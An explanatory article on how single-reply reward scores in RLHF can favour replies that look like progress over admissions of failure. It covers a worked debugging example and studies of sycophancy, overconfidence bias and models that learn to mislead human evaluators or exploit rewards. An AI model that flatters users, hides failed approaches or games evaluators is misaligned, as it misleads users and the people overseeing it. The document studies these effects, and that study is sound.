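# Single-turn reward signals versus multi-turn outcomes in chat assistant training

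## How chat assistants are trained on scores for single replies

A chat assistant is a large language model that answers a user's messages in a conversation. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. It can then continue a passage, but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by having it imitate written examples and partly by rewarding what it writes. To reward the model, a person or a program scores its text, and the training procedure makes high-scoring text more likely.

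Chat assistants are most commonly trained with a single-turn reward, which scores one reply based only on that reply and the conversation before it. But users want an outcome, such as working code, a correct answer or a purchase that meets a need, and reaching it often takes several turns (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply). A conversation-level reward instead scores the whole conversation. The choice between the two matters most when an approach has failed, because a reply that looks like progress may get a higher single-turn score than one that admits the failure.

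### One comparison, followed through training

The standard way to turn human judgement into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the assistant against that reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation.

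Suppose a user has asked for a cover letter, received one, and written back that it is too long. The conversation so far, including the complaint, is the prompt $x$. The model writes two replies, one that trims every paragraph a little and one that cuts a whole paragraph. A worker reads both and picks the first. The training record contains the prompt $x$, the chosen reply $y_c$ and the rejected reply $y_r$.

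Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gathered data for an early Anthropic assistant by having people compare single replies. Crowdworkers held live conversations with the models. At each assistant turn, they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from it, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. They chose before writing their next message, so the choice could not reflect what the reply led to. The conversation continued only from the chosen reply, so the data did not show what would have followed the rejected one.

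The comparisons then train the reward model, a language model altered to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for a history and a reply. The link between those numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a general model of pairwise comparisons:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

If the reward model gives the trimmed letter 1.2 and the cut letter 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person picks the trimmed letter is about 73 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the worker's actual choice. The worker picked the trimmed letter, so this loss is about 0.31. If the worker had picked the cut letter, the loss would have been about 1.31 and the correction to the reward model would have been larger. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine replies to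 each prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 such pairs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore means that people would probably choose the reply over the alternatives, which may all be poor.

In the last step the assistant receives a history, writes a reply, and gets the reward model's number for it. Bai and colleagues subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

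$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score, "policy" is the usual word for the model in training, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The weight $\lambda$ was only 0.001.

Three algorithms for updating the model recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which both of the 2022 projects used, makes better-than-expected replies more likely while limiting how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. All three can work with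 single replies, but developers still have to decide how much of a conversation the reward should cover.

### From a conversation to separate decisions

Training data for assistants contains plenty of long conversations. Lambert explains that developers commonly turn each one into many prompts, each containing the history up to some point, and train the assistant to produce the next reply. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler version, which trains only on the last reply and treats every earlier turn as fixed context. They add that in this version the earlier replies come from another model, so the assistant practises on histories unlike the ones it will create for itself.

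In Bai and colleagues' procedure, the assistant wrote one reply to each prompt, and the score came at the end of that reply. Their terms can mislead because they call a full conversation a "trajectory" and each reply a "timestep", which sounds like training over whole conversations. In *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey later extended to papers from April 2026, Li, Shen and colleagues make a more useful distinction between static and interactive settings. In a static setting, the histories are fixed in advance, which can be true even of a dataset of ten-turn conversations. In an interactive setting, the assistant's reply changes what the user says next.

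Reinforcement learning has a name for the static, one-decision problem. It is a contextual bandit, after the one-armed bandit of the casino: the player looks at the situation, pulls one lever, collects a payout, and the round is over. The InstructGPT paper uses the term for its own set-up. Leaving out the drift penalty, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

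The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ whose replies $y$ to histories $x$ from a dataset $D$ get the highest average score. The objective does not include the user's next message.

The sequential problem is a Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is the transcript up to the user's latest message, the action $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, and the user's answer carries the conversation to the next state. The objective becomes

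$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for giving reply $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the average runs over whole conversations $\tau$ of $T$ turns that this assistant and its users produce together, and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A conversation-level reward fits the same formula, with every term zero except the last. With $T=1$ the problem shrinks back to the bandit, and with $\gamma=0$ each reply answers only for its own score.

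A "step" can also mean a single token, one of the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes both the token and turn versions. A token-level calculation may cover hundreds of steps within one reply without taking any later turn into account.

In principle, the one-step version need not lose anything. A rater who can tell that a shortened application letter omits the one qualification the advertisement asks for will mark it down, so the score reflects a forecast of the letter's consequences. If raters forecast perfectly, the one-step and multi-turn objectives could favour the same replies. *COBALT* (2026) defends the one-step version on different grounds, for code that a model writes over several attempts, with a failing test returned after each. A bad attempt does not prevent the next one from being right, a property called one-step recoverability,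 so training can treat each attempt as its own bandit problem.

*Dr. Kernel* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a related task, in which a model was trained to write and then improve small programs for graphics processors. Setting $\gamma$ to 0, so that first attempts got no credit for their effect on later ones, made the first attempts themselves substantially worse. Both papers concern code that a computer can run. Recoverability seems a much stronger assumption for conversations with people, since someone who spends an afternoon following bad advice cannot recover that time.

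### Three questions about any reward

It helps to check three things about every training scheme, all of which a developer can change. The first is the reward's horizon, meaning the number of later turns or events it takes into account. The second is whether the scorer has real results to go on or only a convincing text. The third is whether a reply can earn reward for admitting that an approach has not worked or that a task is not done.

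How much of a conversation a score covers is separate from whether it is based on a real result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert lists as the newest of the main post-training methods, can reward a single mathematical answer because a program has confirmed it. That reward is based on a real result but doesn't account for later turns. A model that grades a finished ten-turn conversation has access to the whole exchange, but may still have only the text to judge by.

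Standard RLHF scores each reply without counting later turns, and its raters mostly judge the text. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Scoring real results instead does not fully solve the problem. In the *Dr. Kernel* experiments, training stopped improving after about 50 steps without a separate check for programs that got reward by cheating.

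Researchers on the same Anthropic project tested their reward models on hand-written pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. In one pair, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant says it does not know and suggests a web search. The worse reply is fluent and detailed but gives the number of electors as 270, when there are 538. The reward model strongly favoured the worse reply. In each of its three most confident mistakes on the test, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

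The example deserves some caution. Overall accuracy on the test was 86 percent, against a reported human average of 75. People wrote the misleading replies, but the reward model had trained only on machine-written replies. The example also concerns abstention, or declining to answer for lack of knowledge, rather than reporting a failed attempt.

Single-reply scores don't always penalize an assistant for declining. On prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, Bai and colleagues thought that "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Earlier versions of their assistant overlearned this and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Scoring one reply at a time can therefore reward holding back, if the people comparing replies prefer it. The effect of the scores depends on what those people compare and what they can check, as well as on how much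 of the conversation the reward covers.

### Longer horizons, before and after RLHF

Long-horizon rewards are older than scores for single replies. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning before language models was multi-turn by nature. AlphaGo, for example, played a full game of Go and learned from the win or loss at the end. Even in the 2017 work that launched modern RLHF, people compared stretches of play in Atari games.

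Dialogue researchers had also noticed the problem before RLHF assistants existed. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, argued that neural dialogue systems usually learned from single-turn conversations and could not account for a conversation's long-term success. One of its remedies was reinforcement learning on simulated dialogues between two agents. It also aimed to train systems out of producing dull replies such as "I don't know what you are talking about". Uninformative admissions like this are also a defect, so a reward for admissions has to distinguish them from informative ones.

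Multi-turn training has since come back, mostly for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a major way to train agents and notes that many methods give one reward to a whole run. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an open Chinese model, describes a reinforcement learning stage in real and synthetic environments. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the developers trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merged them into one. It also describes a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once so that agents can execute commands. These reports are good evidence that developers train models on long coding and tool-use tasks, but weak evidence about how the same models learn to handle an ordinary request for advice.

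Research on conversation itself now often uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the user so that training can continue past the first reply. *MIMESIS* (2026) samples groups of complete conversations with a simulated user and applies GRPO to a task reward. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses a similar method for airline and retail customer service. Its simulated user cannot see the raw results of the agent's tool calls, so it reacts to what the agent tells it.

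*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) limits conversations to three turns and uses eight rollouts per example (a rollout is a reply or conversation that the model generates during training for scoring). The project also had to extend TRL, a widely used open-source training library, to support training on multi-turn rollouts.

One reason for stopping early is the computation that longer conversations require. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that standard online training needs fresh conversations at every update, so the computation needed to generate them grows with the number of turns. Another difficulty is assigning credit to individual turns. In the scheme that *One Model, All Roles* builds on, every turn receives the same end-of-conversation reward. If the conversation ends well, an honest "this isn't working" partway through earns the same reward as the mistake that made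 it necessary.

Developers have not disclosed how much of this has reached the best-known assistants. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still gives a single step as the usual horizon for RLHF, though he notes that developers can model multi-turn conversations as longer problems. He also writes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. He reports that ChatGPT and Claude went through many rounds of post-training, but the share of those rounds that rewards whole conversations is not public.

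## A failed debugging attempt, scored one reply at a time

A single-turn reward can favour the worse of two replies even when the rater is honest and careful. The following example and its numbers are invented to make each step easy to calculate.

A user's script counts errors in a 30-gigabyte log file. It loads the whole file into memory, but the computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory and runs out. The user wants to keep this design and asks for a patch. The assistant's first patch fails, and the user pastes in the new error message. The assistant could now reply in either of two ways.

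Reply A offers another patch as the fix. The patch deletes unneeded columns right after the script loads the file. The reply includes complete code, a short explanation and an instruction to run the script again. The patch cannot work, because the computer runs out of memory before it reaches the new line.

In Reply B, the assistant admits to the user that loading the whole file has failed and will keep failing on this computer. It proposes reading the file one line at a time, which means rewriting the function that counts the errors.

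A rater who reads both replies without running anything may well prefer A, because it looks nearly finished and B asks the user to start again. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 69 percent chance of being preferred.

Now suppose the conversation continues. If the assistant sends A, the conversation takes four assistant replies in all, counting A, and has a 10 percent chance of success, mostly because the user may spot the real problem unaided. If it sends B, the conversation takes two replies and has a 60 percent chance. Let success be worth 1, and let each reply cost 0.05 for the user's time:

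$$\text{value} = P(\text{success}) - 0.05 \times \text{number of replies}$$

| | Reply A: another patch | Reply B: admission and new approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Replies in all | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 60% |
| Value | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |

The single-turn reward favours A by 0.8, while the outcome favours B by 0.60.

### Two ways a longer horizon can still pick the wrong reply

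Rewarding the whole conversation can repeat the same mistake if the reward is just the sum of the reward model's scores for each reply. Suppose all the later replies in both conversations also score 1.2, since each one looks helpful when it arrives. The conversation that starts with A then totals 4.8, and the one that starts with B totals 1.6. Averaging still favors A, with means of 1.2 and 0.8. Discounting later replies also favors A, because A's conversation scores at least as much as B's at every step.

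The total also depends on an arbitrary constant. Only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so a developer could just as well subtract 2 from every score. The totals would then be −3.2 for A's conversation and −2.4 for B's, and B would win. A training run that adds up raw scores can therefore reward long conversations or short ones, depending on the constant.

The reward can also go wrong because the rater has a false belief about the outcome. Suppose a rater tries to judge the whole conversation but wrongly thinks that A's path succeeds 80 percent of the time. That rater would value A at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which beats B's 0.50. Any believed success rate above 70 percent puts A ahead. Even with the longest possible horizon, the reward favours the doomed patch because the rater has no real result to go on. Model judges that read a finished transcript can make the same mistake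 when the closing message is confident.

### The argument and its premises

The general argument behind the example has three premises:

1. Raters score a reply before they can see what it leads to.
2. Lacking results, they treat signs of progress as evidence of progress. These signs include complete code, a confident tone and agreement with the user's plan.
3. Training turns a modest preference among raters into a strong habit in the assistant.

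If all three hold, the assistant learns to offer another attempt when it should report that the approach has failed. None of them holds in every case, and the evidence varies in quality.

The claim that raters can't see consequences is true of the standard procedure almost by definition. Hindsight feedback, a rating given once the outcome is known, removes this limit, and in many coding tasks running the code does too. A rater who tried patch A on the real file would see it crash without waiting for a later turn. The claim is strongest where no quick test exists, as with advice on a career or a legal dispute, and where raters are too rushed to run one.

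### What raters reward when they cannot check

Much of the evidence that people reward apparent progress dates from 2023 and 2024. It concerns behaviors closely related to the debugging case, such as sounding confident, expressing doubt and agreeing with the user.

A confident tone can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors. The three researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

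| Style of output | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in reverse order of their actual errors, finding the fewest in the authoritative outputs and the most in the cautious ones. The researchers' percentages are based on only a few dozen outputs per style, and the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is hard to attribute to chance.

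In a separate experiment on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to mark errors and another to give overall scores from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error. Reply B offers a way forward, so it is not much like a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that." But the result suggests that an assistant trained on overall scores would score higher by answering wrongly than by declining.

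Raters also mark down doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had an open-source reward model score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human comparisons behind that reward model, raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. They did not favor emphatic confidence, which was slightly more common in the texts they rejected.

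Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between the reward model's average scores for plain and hedged answers would mean that people pick the plain answer more than 99 times in 100. People's actual preference for plain answers was far weaker. The comparison is rough because the test phrases were odd fragments, but it suggests that a reward model can exaggerate the bias of the people it learns from.

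The same project found that hedges help the people who read them. In a trivia game, about 90 percent of participants relied on a plain or emphatic answer, and about 90 percent chose to look the answer up when the assistant hedged. When the hedges matched the assistant's mistakes, players averaged 97 percent accuracy over 50 rounds. Another group got five confident wrong answers within the first 20 rounds. Their accuracy was 76 percent in those rounds and rose only to 86 percent afterwards, although every later answer was expressed with the right level of confidence. Each group had only 25 people, but the result illustrates that a confident mistake can affect how the user treats later replies, which a score for one reply doesn't measure.

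### Agreeing with the user's plan

Reply A also goes along with the user's design, while B contradicts it. Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and then fitted a statistical model to predict which one the worker had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

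The researchers then tested the preference model, or reward model, used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The preference model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 percent of the time. This was a severe test because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

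The difference between a bare and an explained correction is encouraging for the debugging case. A reply that only says "That won't work" would probably score badly, but one that also explains why the memory runs out and offers another approach has a much better chance.

Sycophancy can also produce false admissions of failure. When users responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. An assistant trained to please may therefore admit to mistakes it didn't make when the user is doubtful, as well as hide real failures when the user is hopeful. Counting admissions would miss this problem because the count would include false ones.

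### Recent tests of reward models

Reward models have improved since these studies, but the bias against doubt remains. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of current rankings. The fifth was the older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The researchers took questions with known answers and compared direct statements with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank the replies in this order:

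$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five models reversed the last part of the ranking, scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

This bias turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. The researchers averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct answers, and so obtained a direction $p$ that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ before the model calculated its score:

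$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top} h)\,p$$

After the change, each model scored direct answers higher on questions it could answer and hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1 percent. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead edits the last layer of a reward model. It also aims to correct for confidence, along with length and sycophancy.

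Agreement with the user was harder to remove. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured that suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Removing a single direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. This bias matters more than hedging in the debugging example, because the user proposed the approach that fails.

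Length is a less dependable sign of progress than it used to be. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, acting as the judge, often picked the longer answer even where people had preferred the shorter one. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested instead score correct answers lower for being long. Developers had trained these models on data chosen to remove the earlier bias toward long answers.

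Training can also penalize excessive expressions of doubt. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, does this because a model can hedge everything to avoid being caught in an error. It allows each description a certain number of hedges, with more for longer descriptions. Each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it to about 61 percent of its original value. Rewarding every admission of failure could similarly teach an assistant to give up early.

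Assistants seldom decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. Abstention stayed near zero as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. The paper attributes this both to RLHF, which treats abstention as unhelpful, and to rewards based on checked answers, which usually score an abstention no higher than a wrong answer. The experiment tested only trained models, so it can't separate the effects of the two kinds of reward. It does suggest that rewarding real results won't solve the problem by itself if an honest "I don't know" earns nothing.

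None of these studies compares a fresh attempt at a failing task with an admission that the approach has failed. This gap matters because in reply B the assistant states without hedging that the file will not fit in memory. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" might not penalize B, and might even reward its confident tone. A direct test would take conversations in which an approach has demonstrably failed, pair another attempt with an admission of equal length and confidence, and record which one scores higher. Until someone reports such a test, the preference for A is a plausible extension of the evidence on doubt and sycophancy.

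### How training magnifies a preference

In the example, 31 percent of raters would still pick B. If the assistant simply copied the raters, it would send B nearly a third of the time. Training usually goes further than that. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard training objective, drift penalty included, and use its exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

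Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation strength $\beta$ is 1 divided by the weight on the drift penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$.

Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and nothing else. With $\beta = 1$, training makes it write A 69 percent of the time, the same as the raters' split. This rises to 83 percent with $\beta = 2$ and 98 percent with $\beta = 5$. Even a model that initially wrote B nine times in ten would write A 86 percent of the time after training with $\beta = 5$. Bai and colleagues' penalty weight of 0.001 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1,000, at which the exact solution would almost never include B. Real training runs move towards that solution but stop long before reaching it.

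Training can also reduce a bad habit, because it makes whatever the reward favours more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a type of reply more common exactly when, among the starting model's own replies, those of that type tend to have a higher value of $e^{\beta r}$. If the starting model never writes anything like reply B, training cannot make such replies more common.

A majority of raters on the wrong side is not always enough to cause harm. When optimisation is weak, the direction depends on the raters' average log-odds, which gives lopsided comparisons extra weight. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons 60 percent of raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user's mistake, and that in the tenth only 2 percent do. The average is

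$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.365 - 0.389 = -0.024$$

The average is slightly negative, so the reward slightly favors the correction. A few cases in which nearly every rater can see that the approach won't work could therefore offset many in which raters are mildly fooled.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, increasing the number of replies made agreement with the error more common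 on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the rest, which were the majority.

The correction in the same theory is to subtract a penalty from the scores of replies that agree with a false belief. In the debugging example, subtracting 0.8 from A's score would make the two scores equal, and training would not change the starting proportions of A and B. But to apply the penalty, a developer needs a way to detect approaches that cannot work, and the raters did not know which approaches those were.

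### Does training make wrong work more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this process affects people's judgements. Their programming experiment is the closest of these studies to debugging. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, rewarding it whenever its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

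Training the model raised the share of programs that the students approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The students accepted 29.6 percent of the wrong programs before training and 47.9 percent afterwards. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and harder to read, and they often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. The students could observe real results only for the few cases their tests covered.

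In two further experiments, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another.

The story experiments have a serious problem because the reward models never saw the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this by inspecting the code, and report it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The model in training saw only the story's first few hundred tokens, which in about 87 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could hardly learn to be right, so it could earn reward only by learning to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer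 model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

When the critics kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the exploitation did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but the older model or the prompt may have contributed to the misleading arguments. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

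The story figures are probably too high as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. They are more useful for showing what happens when neither the assistant nor the judge has the facts. The programming result is more reliable. The training code cut off the descriptions of roughly 30 percent of the problems, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

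### Would a judge with perfect foresight be enough?

The main objection to the argument is that the fault lies in the judge's lack of foresight, not in scoring single replies. If a judge could score each reply in the example by its true long-run value, A would score −0.10 and B would score 0.50. One-step training on these scores would favour B, even with no later turns in the calculation. Starting from an even split, it would make the assistant write B 95 percent of the time at $\beta = 5$. MONA, a training method that optimises one step at a time and relies on an overseer's forecast of what each step will lead to, builds on the same idea.

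The objection is right in principle and has some experimental support. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the one a judge rated highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the replies picked by Claude 2's preference model were sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Some sycophantic replies remained because a judge can only choose among the replies the model writes. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on true correctness became more accurate and, when it was wrong, misled people far less often.

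All of these experiments improved the judge without changing the horizon. Most of them scored a single answer to a single question, so a longer horizon would have had no later turns to include. They are good evidence that raters who lack the facts cause problems, but almost no evidence that a conversation-level reward would have fixed those problems.

A perfect judge would still be hard to build for conversations, even with unlimited time to check each reply. The long-run value of a reply depends on what the assistant does afterwards:

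$$Q^{\pi}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{success} - 0.05 \times \text{replies} \;\big|\; x, y, \pi\,\big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the assistant's behaviour in the rest of the conversation. In the example, A is worth −0.10 because the assistant keeps offering patches that can't work. Suppose training teaches it to switch to B's approach as soon as one more patch has failed. The conversation that starts with A then takes three replies and succeeds 60 percent of the time, so A is worth 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. Its disadvantage relative to B shrinks from 0.60 to 0.05, the penalty for one wasted reply. This is the one-step recoverability that *COBALT* relies on. A judge whose scores were perfect at the start of training would be out of date by the end unless someone kept correcting it.

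The right choice can change too. Suppose the extra patch has a real chance $q$ of working, and the assistant reliably changes course if it fails. Trying the patch first is then worth

$$-0.05 + q + (1-q) \times 0.50$$

This exceeds B's 0.50 whenever $q$ is above 10 percent. If an assistant stops at the right time, one more attempt is often the better reply, so a judge that always favoured the admission would also be wrong.

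## Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows: clarifying questions and CollabLLM

Without a judge that can perfectly predict how a conversation will go, a developer can continue it for a few turns and score the reply by what happens. Two projects did this to teach assistants to ask clarifying questions. Like reply B in the debugging example, a clarifying question looks unfinished when the rater reads it, and any benefit comes later.

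### One more exchange before the label

In May 2024, GPT-4 answered the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" with footballers in the Saudi league, and Gemini answered with an American quarterback. Neither reply included a question about which sport the user meant. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that ordinary preference labels cause this, since annotators see only the single reply.

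Their remedy, double-turn preferences, adds one exchange before anyone assigns the label. A simulated user answers the clarifying question, the model replies again, and the first reply gets credit if this final answer is the one the user wanted. People can mean different things by the same question, so the procedure simulates $k$ users, one for each accepted answer:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

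Here $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ wants, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's final answer to that user, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets the same kind of score, except that every user receives the same $\hat{y}$.

Suppose one user means soccer and another means American football. Naming Ronaldo satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then gives each user the right name. If it names the wrong quarterback, asking also scores 0.5. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

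If the model doesn't know the answer in either sport, the clarifying question and a wrong answer both score 0, so the tie rule labels the wrong answer as preferred.

The researchers trained three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They first trained each model to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then used DPO to train it on pairs of replies. The test set was 1,960 real search queries from AmbigQA, of which 1,172 have several right answers depending on how the question is read. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found.

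| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The single-turn reward model was Starling, a public model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. It ranked the same candidate questions without access to the conversation that followed. Double-turn labels beat Starling's rankings by roughly 4 to 5 points of F1 on each base model, and on Llama 3 those rankings did slightly worse than imitation alone. This is a clean comparison of single-turn and double-turn scoring, but every system in it always asks a question. It therefore measures whether looking ahead picks better questions, but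 not whether it makes an assistant more likely to ask one.

The last row is closer to that second issue, and the result is weaker. These models asked clarifying questions about 56 to 61 percent of the time and lost much of the benefit of asking, because asking raised F1 even on questions with only one accepted answer. Some of that benefit may have come from hints, since the simulated user has access to the intended answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but less direct clues could still get through.

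Zhang and colleagues report an overall gain of 3 percent over existing methods in judging when to ask a clarifying question. Their measure counts a direct answer as the right choice if the question was unambiguous and the model's answer would have been correct. With Llama 2, the double-turn model chose correctly 61.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for random choices with the same share of direct answers. But its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the random choices and 59.0 percent for a separate classifier. The model seems to have learned when a clarifying question would help it get the answer, which isn't quite the same as recognizing that the user was unclear.

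### The multiturn-aware reward

Factual questions have short answers, and one exchange is usually enough to settle what the user meant. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, applied the same principle to longer work: writing documents, programming and solving mathematics problems. They score a reply $y$, given the conversation so far $x$ and the user's goal $g$, by its average result over possible futures $f$:

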